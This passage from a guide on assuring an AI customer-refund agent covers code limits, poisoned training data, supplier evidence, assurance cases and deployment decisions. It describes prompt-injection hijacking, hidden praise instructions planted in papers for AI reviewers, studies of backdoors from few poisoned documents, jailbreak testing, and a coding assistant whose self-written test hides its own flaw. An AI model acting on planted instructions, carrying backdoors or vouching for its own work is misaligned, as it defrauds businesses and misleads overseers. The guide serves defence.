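The same principle protects customers' records. The lookup tool should accept no customer name or number from the model, and return only the orders of the person who has logged in. An email's sender address isn't enough to identify the customer, because anyone can forge it. A hijacked model can still request another customer's record, but the tool won't return it. No test could prove that the agent never discloses another customer's record, but this restriction supports that claim. The retailer should also start a new conversation for each customer, because a record left over from the previous customer would already be in the model's input.

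The $2,000 limit covers one attacker with 10 accounts. If a working message spread on a public forum, 5,000 customers could each use it once and take $1 million in total without breaking the monthly rule. The retailer could add a daily limit on all automatic refunds and send every claim to staff once that limit is reached. Vandals might then use up the limit each morning to make honest customers wait, but that delay is a much smaller loss than $1 million.

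### Human approval

These rules send more claims to staff, including those from honest customers who return two items in a month. Human approval is useful where code can't decide, but people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Willison worries that even experts will do this, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

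One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals an agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. One that tracked where data came from, and asked only when an action would break a policy, needed 32 and completed no fewer tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, also uses the policies when it plans, and needed about 17.

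Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons overstated the drawbacks of containment. Researchers compared protected agents that could never ask for help with unprotected agents that acted freely, although a careful company would make an unprotected agent ask for approval constantly. When nobody was available to approve anything, Prudentia, a protected agent, completed 59.1% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent that always had to ask completed 24.3%.

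Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. An email that lists ten jobs then needs one approval instead of ten, but one careless approval authorises all ten jobs. The experiments assumed that people would reject every malicious action, so they don't measure how often a tired person would approve one.

The information a clerk sees when reviewing a refund matters as much as how often the clerk has to review one. If the refund agent writes a summary of each claim, a thief who controls the agent also controls the summary. The clerk should see the order, the courier's record and the account's earlier refunds, taken directly from the database.

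### Harm that the rules allow

Rules protect only against losses that somebody thought of. Suppose the agent can also change the delivery address on an order. A thief who has guessed an order number might redirect an $800 television without breaking any rule about refunds. The retailer therefore has to consider what a stranger could do with each tool, including those added later.

Even a complete set of rules allows some loss. The thief can still take his $2,000, and a customer who lies about a lost parcel can still get $200. Tests of the model still help show how much of the permitted loss an attacker would manage to take.

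Some attacks work without the AI using any tools. Rescorla points out that containment can stop an attacker from making an agent delete files, but not from making it write a favourable review. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers telling any AI reviewer to praise them. Restricting the AI's tools would not protect an editor who relied on such a review.

The refund agent's replies can also cost the retailer money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. If the refund agent promises $5,000 in an email, the payment software will block the payment, but the customer may still have a claim. For messages about money, the retailer can use fixed templates, one of the guardrails that Hong and colleagues studied, and let the payment software fill in the amount. The agent would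 still write its other replies freely, so a thief could still get it to insult him and post the reply online.

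## Evidence from training data, suppliers and development practice

The retailer can check the payment rules because it wrote them, but it didn't build the model that reads its customers' emails. Tests of that model can miss a backdoor that responds to a phrase no tester typed. Further evidence can come from what data the developers used to build the system, who could change it and what the developers checked. Aviation authorities relied on this kind of evidence when they couldn't test software for a billion hours.

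### Architectural risk analysis

Engineers can do an architectural risk analysis without running the system. They draw its parts and the flows of data between them, then ask what an attacker could supply, change or read at each part.

The Berryville Institute's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to language models, building on the institute's 2020 list of 78 risks in machine learning generally. It follows the data from the outside world through the training set, the learning algorithm and the evaluation to the finished model and its outputs. It identifies 81 risks and singles out ten as the most important. The top risk is recursive pollution, in which models' mistakes end up on the internet and developers then train new models on them.

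According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), 23 of the 81 risks arise inside the "black box", the stages that only the developer can see. Developers have to decide how to handle those risks and, as McGraw complained to Duo, they don't tell buyers what they decided. The retailer can't fix these risks itself and often can't tell whether anyone has.

The number 81 means little by itself, since the analysts could have split one risk into three. The institute offers the list as a baseline for studying a particular system. For the refund agent, an analyst might start with the rule that the software pays only if the courier has recorded a return. If the courier scans the label and never opens the box, a customer can return an empty box and collect $200. Testing the agent with attack emails wouldn't reveal this flaw, because the customer doesn't need to fool the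 model. An analysis that finds no flaws is weaker evidence than one that finds some, since the result depends on what the analyst thought to ask.

### Poisoned training data

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning says developers can make real progress by cleaning up their "WHAT piles", its name for training data. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw said the data sets are too big to check and asked what "clean" even means. Comparing two data sets properly would also be expensive, because a developer would have to train a model on each, and McGraw put the cost of one large model at over $100 million.

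In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model, or for a backdoor that makes a model pay refunds.

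Still, a spot check proves little when an attack can need so few documents. Suppose a developer has 200 million training documents and 250 are poisoned, which is one in 800,000. Reviewers reading at random would have to read about 2.4 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering one. At a minute each, that is about 20 years of work for one person, who would also have to recognise the poison. Even if the developer could vouch for 99.99% of the documents, the remaining 20,000 would be 80 times as many as the attack needed. Software can scan every document, but it finds only the kinds of poison its programmers expected.

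Adding clean data may not help either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a study of small models, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data. One plausible explanation is that the clean examples teach the model when *not* to misbehave, which ties the bad behaviour more closely to its trigger. If so, a developer can't show that a suspicious batch is safe by training a test model on that batch alone.

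Records of where data came from can show which sources a developer used, when it copied them and who edited them afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a file since a given date. If a website later turns out to have been poisoned, a developer with good records can work out which models trained on it. But the records can't show that the website was harmless when the developer copied it, or what a model learned from it.

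The retailer faces the same problem if it trains the model further on its own correspondence. The attacker in its security claim can send up to 1,000 messages a month, so he could put 250 emails into the archive in about eight days. Poisoning the model during further training may take more or fewer examples than it did in the 2025 experiment, but the retailer has no good reason to test this on live customers. It could leave customers' emails out of the training data. If it includes them, it should record which account sent each one. It should also keep a copy of the model from before this training, because deleting a poisoned email doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

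### What a maturity score counts

A buyer who can't inspect the training data can look at the supplier's security practices instead. For ordinary software, the best-known record of these practices is BSIMM, the Building Security In Maturity Model, which began in 2008 with interviews of nine executives who ran software security programmes. In the 2018 edition, *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, McGraw, Migues and West describe how assessors interview a firm's security leaders in person and record which of 116 activities the firm carries out. The activities fall into 12 groups, such as training, code review and penetration testing, and each activity has one of three maturity levels.

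A firm's score is the number of activities the assessors observed. Scores among the 120 firms in that edition ran from 5 to 79. Of these firms, 105 used outside penetration testers, but only 42 put security terms in all their contracts with suppliers and 12 imposed a security policy on suppliers.

BSIMM's charts plot the highest level a firm reached in each group, so a firm with one advanced code-review activity and none of the basic ones gets the top mark for code review.

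BSIMM counts a firm's security activities, not its breaches, so a firm can improve on it without becoming any harder to attack. McGraw and colleagues present BSIMM as pure observation and say they aren't recommending the activities they record. But they also write that the 12 most common activities are found in "highly successful initiatives", and that participating firms measurably improve over time.

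The current edition, BSIMM16, covers 128 activities and 111 organisations, according to Black Duck's *The standard for AppSec maturity*. Black Duck (2026), which publishes the model, reports that AI is now the main force changing software security programmes. For example, the number of teams using risk rankings to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy rose by 12%. This is relevant to software that AI writes, but helps little in judging whether an AI agent can withstand a hostile email.

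The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning expects that a similar measure would "probably" work for AI. One company already sells something like it. UltraViolet Cyber's *AI Security Program Assessment* uses interviews to rate 64 activities as established, emerging or unobserved, which count for 1, 0.5 and 0. Its sample firm has 13 established and 36 emerging activities:

> (13 + 36 × 0.5) / 64 = 48%

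A firm that has started 49 of the 64 activities but established only 13 scores 48%. A firm with 31 established activities and nothing else under way would get the same score. The second firm might be excellent or might have neglected the controls that matter most, so a buyer would need to see the individual ratings.

The comparison data come from UltraViolet Cyber's *AISec Study*, which covers only ten organisations, though BSIMM started with nine. The study's categories include data governance, runtime monitoring and incident response. For a firm like the retailer, it would be useful to observe whether anyone reviews the refunds that the payment software blocks, and whether a second person must approve a new tool for the agent.

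Even a thorough assessment describes the firm rather than the product. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes its model as a way to improve a security programme and "not a measurement of any single AI project".

### Whether better practice goes with fewer breaches

A maturity score would be good evidence of security if firms with higher scores suffered fewer successful attacks. Researchers have looked for this relationship in ordinary software and networks, and simple comparisons often find that firms with higher scores are successfully attacked more often.

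In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory survey of Israeli firms and found that those with more security controls were more likely to report an incident. Firms often buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it.

To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used government guidance issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Among 993 firms that knew of the guidance, those that said they had fully implemented it had an average of 15.8 of 20 controls, and 42% had handled an incident in the past year. The others averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled an incident. The researchers adjusted for size, industry and other characteristics, and attributed the remaining difference in incidents to the extra controls. For the riskiest firms, they estimate that adopting six basic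 controls, such as prompt updates and two-factor authentication, cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

That is a very large effect for a gap of 1.1 controls. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance probably also runs its controls more carefully, and with this method the effect of that care would appear as an effect of the *number* of controls. "Incidents" also included attempted attacks that staff had to deal with, even if the attacks failed. The study is decent evidence that diligent firms have less trouble, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding one more control.

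Research on open-source software produced a similar reversal. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared packages' automated scores for security practices with their reported flaws. Packages with higher scores had more reported flaws, and the practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) repeated the comparison on about 146,000 packages, but also counted flaws in the other software each package relied on and allowed for the package's age, size and popularity. It found that higher scores went with fewer open flaws and quicker updates. Higher-scoring packages also seemed to replace vulnerable components faster, but a comparison of similar projects suggested that the projects' characteristics might explain this.

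The newer result is more believable because its data are better. But if changing how researchers count flaws can reverse the result, one favourable study should earn a supplier little credit.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents. It mainly concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether the firm has it. Two-factor authentication reduced the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. Yet when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, two-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. This may be because some firms left accounts uncovered or faced attackers who could get round it. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* quotes a later Marsh report that also stresses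 full deployment and proper configuration.

The review also shows that much of a firm's security record has nothing to do with its practices. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A small supplier may therefore have a clean history only because it was a small target.

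Certification has the same weakness as a maturity score. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev point out in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* (2025) that the credit-reporting company Equifax held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when attackers stole data on 147.9 million people in 2017. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, requires firms to deal with known security flaws, but employees had failed to fix one. Some subsidiaries had relied on the certificate instead of reviewing their own security.

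Danylak and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 437 participants imagined working for a certified cloud company. Telling them that breaking the rules would probably lose the company customers made them less willing to comply. The effect surprised the researchers and may not hold in real workplaces, but it should concern buyers who ask only for a certificate.

Narrower certificates may do better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in its *Cyber Essentials brochure* that it chose the scheme's five controls to counter one specific kind of attacker, who works over the internet with publicly known tools. It reports that companies with these controls are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance, though some of that difference is probably due to the sort of company that adopts them. The threat model also doesn't fit the refund agent, because a thief can email the agent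 through a channel the retailer opened on purpose, and up-to-date software and a good firewall won't stop him.

None of these studies tested whether good practice makes an AI system harder to manipulate. The retailer can reasonably reject a supplier with no security programme, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of monthly losses just because a supplier has an excellent one.

### What to ask a supplier who won't reveal the data

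McGraw proposes that closed models come with something like the ingredients label on a can of food, listing what went into the model and how the developer trained it further. Software firms already publish a similar list of components, called a software bill of materials, and Black Duck found that nearly 30% more organisations were producing them. Software buyers can check that list against public databases of known flaws. Buyers of AI models have no such database of poisoned documents, so an ingredients label would mostly help them spot doubtful sources and ask about them.

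A supplier can answer many useful questions without handing over its training data. The retailer could ask which broad kinds of source the supplier used, whether it trains on customers' conversations, and how many people can change the training data or the finished model without a second person's approval. It could also ask whether the supplier has ever planted harmless "poison" in its own data to see how much its screening caught. If the screening found 940 of 1,000 planted documents, the supplier would have a measured detection rate, which is stronger evidence than a statement that it "rigorously filters" its data. That rate would apply only to poison similar to the planted documents.

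If a supplier won't publish an answer, an independent auditor could inspect its records in confidence and report on specific points. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* lists the selection of training data, the training process and testing among the topics a provider's audit policies should cover. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a check on whether the customer has assessed its providers. The retailer should read an audit's scope before its conclusion, because even a flawless audit of the supplier's offices and payroll system could be irrelevant to the AI system's security.

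A small shop can't negotiate much of this, but it can compare what suppliers publish and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to rely less on the model. If nobody will say who can alter the model, the shop should assume that somebody can and limit the agent's permissions accordingly.

### Silent updates

All this evidence concerns a particular version of a model, and the supplier may replace that version without telling anyone. The supplier may train the model further, change a filter or rewrite its hidden instructions while the name on the retailer's invoice stays the same.

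Suppose the retailer sends its 300 attack emails over three weeks, and none succeeds. It later learns that the supplier changed the model after the 200th. Only 100 trials tested the current version, so the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 3%, not 0.99%. The attacker in the retailer's claim could therefore win an average of up to $5,900 a month instead of $1,990. The first 200 trials are still useful evidence if the change was small, but the retailer doesn't know how big it was.

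The retailer should therefore ask for an exact version identifier, notice before any change and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The identifier must cover the supplier's filters and hidden instructions as well as the model. If the supplier won't agree, the retailer can send the same 50 harmless questions every morning, with randomness set as low as the interface allows, and look for a sudden change in the replies. This would catch a new model that writes differently, but it could easily miss an update that changes only how the model responds to an attack.

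A model that the retailer can download and run itself avoids the problem, because the files change only when the retailer changes them. The retailer can record the files' fingerprint with the test results. However, it would have to install the developer's security fixes itself, and it might know no more about the training data than before.

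## Combining the evidence into an assurance case

By this stage the retailer may have a script that checks its payment rules, 300 attack emails that all failed, reports from two teams of testers and a supplier's answers about training data. It still has to explain how, together, these support its security claim. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and records what would defeat the claim. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write similar documents, usually called safety cases.

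### The parts of the argument

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a method that starts from a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims that are easier to check. An argument step explains why the sub-claims together are enough. A side-claim states the conditions under which that step works, for example that the sub-claims cover every way the agent can pay out money. Evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. A defeater is a fact that would invalidate a step, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) allows defeaters against claims, arguments and evidence. Much of the remaining doubt is often in the side-claims, so Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write them out.

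In an assurance case, the writer first states a result and then argues for what it means, because these are separate claims. For example, it may be hard to dispute that an agent paid nothing in response to 300 test emails. Concluding that attackers seldom get money from the agent requires a separate argument that attackers write emails like those 300.

### The refund agent's case

The retailer's top claim is that an outsider with 10 accounts and 1,000 messages a month can get no more than $2,000 a month in refunds he isn't owed, and can never get another customer's record. Its case might look like this:

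| Sub-claim | Rests on | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account gets at most one automatic refund, of at most $200, in any 31 days | Code | A script requests forbidden refunds, and the payment software rejects them | Two simultaneous requests both succeed |
| One attacker controls at most 10 accounts | Assumption | The retailer opens accounts only for people who have bought something | Accounts are cheap to open |
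| The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Code | Engineers ask the tool for other people's orders, and it refuses | A thief logs in with a stolen password |
| Each conversation starts without earlier customers' data | Code | Engineers inspect the model's full input | The retailer trained the model on old emails |
| The agent has no other way to pay money or disclose records | Tests | Two expert teams attacked the whole system and found none | Somebody adds a tool after the tests |
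| The system in use is the one on record | Assumption | The supplier has promised notice of changes | The supplier changes the model silently |

The first two sub-claims limit losses to $2,000 (10 accounts × 1 refund × $200). That limit doesn't depend on the 300 emails, which support a separate claim that most attackers would take much less. This second claim is useful to managers but weaker.

Now suppose a thief can easily open 100 accounts. The payment software still works as intended and pays each account no more than $200 a month, but the possible loss rises to $20,000 a month. The testers could not have found this because the retailer gave each team only 10 accounts, to match the claim.

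*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a set of rules under which an unanswered defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, up to the top claim. The retailer could try to refute this one by paying a tester to open as many accounts as possible in a week. If the tester manages 60, the retailer has to change the system or the claim. It could cap automatic refunds to all accounts less than a year old at a combined $2,000 a month and send the rest to staff, although a patient thief could open accounts a year ahead. Or it could change the figure in the claim to $20,000 and ask its managers whether they accept that.

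### Why confidence does not multiply or average

Managers will probably ask for a single confidence figure for the whole case. If they are 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims, multiplying gives 74%. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a small part of a case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for that part to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events.

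Multiplying is right only if the doubts about each sub-claim are independent. The retailer's overall confidence is 95% if one hidden fact would make all six sub-claims false together, and 70% if no two of them could be false at once. In Barrett and colleagues' example, three sub-claims were about detecting a new kind of attack, updating the case and taking the system offline. Doubts about these might not be independent, because one overworked team might be responsible for all three. Multiplying also penalises careful authors, because every extra sub-claim they include lowers the overall confidence.

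Averaging the confidence in each sub-claim can overstate confidence in the whole argument. If confidence is 99% in five sub-claims and 10% in a sixth, the average is 84%, but if the argument needs all six, confidence in the whole can't exceed 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts, but no longer do so for general use. Both calculations nearly always give a very low figure for the top claim, and they largely ignore why an argument has several sub-claims. The sub-claims may all be necessary, like the refund limit and the number of accounts, or they may be alternative reasons to believe the same thing, in which case a second reason should usually *raise* confidence.

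Adding a second argument to an assurance case may raise confidence less than people expect. Two arguments that each leave a 10% doubt justify 99% confidence only if those doubts are independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a system supported by testing that found no failures and a proof that the software matched its specification. A mistake in the specification would undermine the proof and probably also mislead the testers about which outputs were correct. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left, but in others a successful proof lowered confidence.

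The refund agent can show how that happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the retailer's written refund rules are too loose and count some thefts as refunds it owes. Testers use the rules to score attacks, and a programmer checks the payment code against them. If the rules are loose, every agent passes both checks. If they are sound, a secure agent always passes the attack test and an insecure one passes 5% of the time, while the code check is so strict that it passes only 20% of secure agents and 10% of insecure ones. Starting from even odds:

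| Evidence | Chance that the agent is secure |
|---|---|
| Passed the attack test | 87% |
| Passed the code check | 60% |
| Passed both | 73% |

Either result alone justifies more confidence in the agent, but the two together justify less than the attack test alone, because an agent seldom passes such a strict code check unless the rules are loose. The two results raise the chance of loose rules from 10% to 52%. These numbers are extreme, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

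*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the people who attack a system from those who protect it, which can reduce shared mistakes. For the refund agent, the testers should also decide independently which refunds are owed.

Some authors count defeaters instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score such as "9 of 11 resolved", but nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The retailer's score would look respectable even if one of the two unresolved defeaters was the thief with 100 accounts.

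Verbal estimates can mislead as badly as numerical ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood a "fair chance" of success differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over engineers' worries about cold seals. They had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement captures confidence. They now check the logic first, then the defeaters, and estimate probabilities last. For a case as small as the retailer's, the table of sub-claims is probably more useful to managers than any percentage.

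### A published case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full case for a more dangerous product, a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer protects it with refusal training, filters and account bans. The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. Three sub-claims support it: the harm could come only through one route, the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk on that route below the limit, and the safeguards stay in place.

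The main evidence comes from testers who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long this takes. A model then converts their times into yearly harm:

> *a* × *D* × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The average depends on how long people keep trying, and safeguards lower it by slowing every attempt. Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 requests and could get 10 a day from an unprotected assistant, so he would finish in 30 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, he reaches the same chance of success only after 90 days, and most people may have given up by then. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without any assistant and compares the difference with the limit.

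Banning the testers would repeatedly interrupt this work, so they keep their accounts and receive a time penalty each time they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, much as the retailer's tester would.

Because somebody may find a better jailbreak after release, the developer keeps testing and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a jailbreak had defeated all the safeguards, so a month was fast enough. A real developer would have to replace both figures with its own.

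Writing the argument out makes it easy to see where the evidence is thin. The only evidence for four steps is "expert assessment", including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the experts chose cautious values for the model. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make them all err on the side of caution. Another step relies on the observation that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour well enough to survive safety testing. A developer would have to check that again for every new language model.

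Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm. A thief needs only one working email to get money from the refund agent, so a one-month response would be far too slow, and the retailer has to rely on limits in code.

### Guarantees with and without public tests

Some guarantees in an assurance case have no published tests to support them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models that suppliers rent out as online services, and found that public benchmarks almost exclusively measure whether a model keeps to its rules and instructions under attack.

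| Guarantee | How it could fail for the refund agent | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its rules and instructions | A hidden instruction gets a refund paid | Many |
| The shared service leaks nothing through its timing | Another of the supplier's customers works out the agent's instructions from response times | None |
| The supplier runs and bills for the model it promised | The supplier substitutes a cheaper model | None |
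| Attackers cannot run up costs | An email makes the model reason at enormous length | None |

The untested guarantees do fail. In one audit that Zhou and colleagues cite, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave different outputs from the models Meta had released. In another, 7 of 17 suppliers reused stored computations from one customer's prompts for other customers, which can let an outsider test guesses about those prompts. Researchers have also planted text that slowed reasoning models by up to 46 times, and none of the 50 defences in the review addresses attacks that raise running costs.

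Even the well-tested guarantee has less support than the number of benchmarks suggests. Of 20 defences meant to make a model follow its rules, only five had been fully tested against adaptive attackers, while seven had been partially tested and eight not at all.

Protections can also fail when developers combine them. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which filters around a model leaked information that the model's privacy guarantee was meant to protect. None of the 120 studies tested how protections in different parts of a service work together, so an assurance case that only lists the protections is incomplete.

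A customer can check a rented open model by comparing its answers with those of the original. With a closed model, the customer can only look for changes over time, as the retailer does when it sends the same 50 questions every morning. The retailer should therefore leave "the system in use is the one on record" marked as an assumption.

### Developers' proof that their measures suffice

Developers rarely publish the reasoning that connects their protections to an acceptable level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' safety policies in December 2025, and none proved that its measures were sufficient against model theft or misuse. The highest score for proof that misuse safeguards were sufficient was 25%. Six developers received it, some for promising to stress-test those safeguards. Amazon scored 50% on proof for its security measures because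 it verifies some of them with formal methods. No developer set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

The scores measure what developers promise in the documents. A developer may do better than its published policy or fail to follow it, and buyers can't tell which from the policy. A supplier's safety framework therefore belongs in the retailer's assurance case as a statement of intent.

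### Biased authors, polished documents and AI-written evidence

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues warn that these writers may, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. They propose appointing challengers with the opposite goal, like a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer, so that the two biases correct each other. This seems right, provided the challengers get enough time and access, but the evidence that it works is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite one case in which outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system might launch by accident.

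A polished document can also hide a weak argument, sometimes because a word changes meaning partway through. The retailer's top claim forbids disclosing another customer's record, but its testers may have counted only disclosures of complete records. An agent that confirmed a stranger's street name would then pass the test even though it violated the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording in the case every defeater and what the case's writers did about it. Readers can then see which objections the writers considered, though these may be only the easy ones.

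AI can produce convincing evidence in minutes, including evidence about its own work. Suppose the retailer asks a coding assistant to write the monthly refund limit and the script that tests it. If the assistant takes "a month" to mean a calendar month in both, the test passes, and nobody notices that a thief can collect the full limit just before the end of a month and again just after. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) calls this self-attestation. It recommends using a check that the AI didn't write and can't change, such as an older set of tests, and keeping the AI away from the logs and the approval rules. A second AI model isn't a real check if it has the same prompts, tools and data.

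Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of one OpenAI model play experts in 40 roles and estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The panel estimated a 67% chance that developers have reasons not to shut a product down, and ten runs gave similar answers. It also did well on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. But agreement among copies of one model mainly shows that the model is consistent, since they can all be wrong for the same reason.

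### Independent challenge and the questions to ask first

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the people who write an assurance case look for defeaters first, followed by coworkers outside the team and then people outside the organization. These outsiders need the right to publish what they find, or at least to write their own report. None of the 12 developers' frameworks promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

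Challengers can't investigate everything at once, so they should start with defeaters that are likely to hold and cheap to check. Somebody can find out in an afternoon whether the retailer's website lets one person open several accounts. Looking for poisoned training data could take months and settle nothing. A reviewer with only an hour might ask:

1. Do the words in the top claim mean the same thing in every sub-claim and test?
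2. Which assumption would undo the most evidence if it were false, and who has tried to disprove it?
3. Which pieces of evidence came from the same people, tools or data?
4. What did the authors look for that could have shown the system was insecure, and which results did they leave out?
5. Could the AI that produced a piece of evidence also have changed the way somebody checked it?
6. What change would make the case out of date, and how soon would anyone notice?

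A reviewer can test the answer to the last question. Dykstra proposes making a deliberate change and timing how long it takes someone to identify the claims it affects. The retailer's reviewer could add a gift-card tool to the test copy of the agent without telling the case's authors. If they take three weeks to notice, a similar change to the live agent could leave the retailer relying on outdated tests for that long.

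## Deciding whether to deploy and managing the remaining risk

Once a reviewer has challenged the assurance case, the retailer's managers have to decide what to do with the refund agent, and they have options besides approving or rejecting it.

| Decision | Evidence that fits it | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Limits in code keep the worst loss within what the managers accept, and every objection to those limits has an answer | The agent pays up to $200, once per account in any 31 days |
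| Deploy with fewer permissions | The evidence covers some tools but not the most dangerous one | The agent drafts refunds, and staff pay them |
| Pilot | The possible loss is small, but nobody knows how the agent will do with real customers | The agent serves 300 customers and pays at most $20 to each |
| Delay | A particular repair or test could change the decision | The retailer first finds out how many accounts one person can open |
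| Refuse | The worst outcome is intolerable, and only the model's good behaviour prevents it | The agent could do its job only with free access to every customer's record |

The retailer could deploy the system fully with the payment rules and the lookup tool if a thief couldn't open 100 accounts. While that problem remains, the retailer could run a pilot with 300 customers whose accounts are more than a year old. Each customer could get one refund of up to $20 in any 31 days, so the group could take at most $6,000 in that time.

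A pilot shows how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes and how many claims end up with staff, but it is poor evidence of whether thieves can exploit the agent. Someone who has found a message that tricks the agent into paying has little reason to use it for $20 if the ceiling will soon be $200. The retailer should therefore base a decision to raise the ceiling on how well its limits have held up under testing, and give little weight to a month without apparent theft.

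Delaying deployment also costs money. If the agent would save $9,000 a month in wages, a $5,000 test that delays deployment by two weeks costs about $9,500 in total. If one attacker can cause at most $2,000 in losses a month, the test would take almost five months to pay for itself, even if it led to a repair that stopped him completely. A test of whether the agent can disclose addresses is easier to justify, because the customers would bear that loss.

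### When a quantity is unknown

Nobody knows how often a skilled thief's messages will fool the model next month, but the retailer can assume that they always will. Even then, the payment software limits the thief to $2,000, so the managers would make the same decision at a success rate of 1% or 100% and don't need to agree on the rate.

A pessimistic value is less useful for the number of attackers, because that number has no natural maximum. The retailer can cap the loss instead of estimating it. Suppose the agent normally pays $2,000 a day in refunds. If the retailer limited all automatic refunds to $3,000 a day, thieves could take about $1,000 on a normal day, or the full $3,000 if they claimed refunds before the honest customers did.

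The retailer can also keep the agent's actions reversible. If it holds every refund for two days, staff can cancel any wrong ones that they notice in time. Most honest customers would probably accept the delay. A disclosed address can't be taken back, so if the retailer can't restrict the lookup tool in code, it shouldn't give the agent that tool.

### Who signs, and for how long

If an AI system issues refunds, the manager whose budget pays for wrong refunds should sign for the remaining risk. The security team can describe that risk, but it will tend to refuse too often because it doesn't receive the savings in wages. A supplier has an incentive to approve too often. If the system could leak customers' addresses, a director should sign for that risk, because the customers who would be harmed have no say in the decision.

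The approval should name the version, the largest loss the manager accepts, the assumptions nobody has confirmed and the person who can switch the agent off. It should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after three months, or as soon as something on the record changes. People will ignore the expiry if it has no consequence, so the software could automatically put the agent back to drafting refunds for staff if nobody renews the approval.

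Insurance Thought Leadership's *Governance Infrastructure Is Key for Agentic AI* similarly argues that a written policy requiring approval for every change to an agent doesn't ensure that people ask for it, and that under pressure they fall back on informal habits. Insurers already keep every version of their pricing algorithms and a record of who approved each change. The retailer could go further and have its software block any version of the agent that lacks a recorded approval.

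### Fourteen hours to notice a mistake

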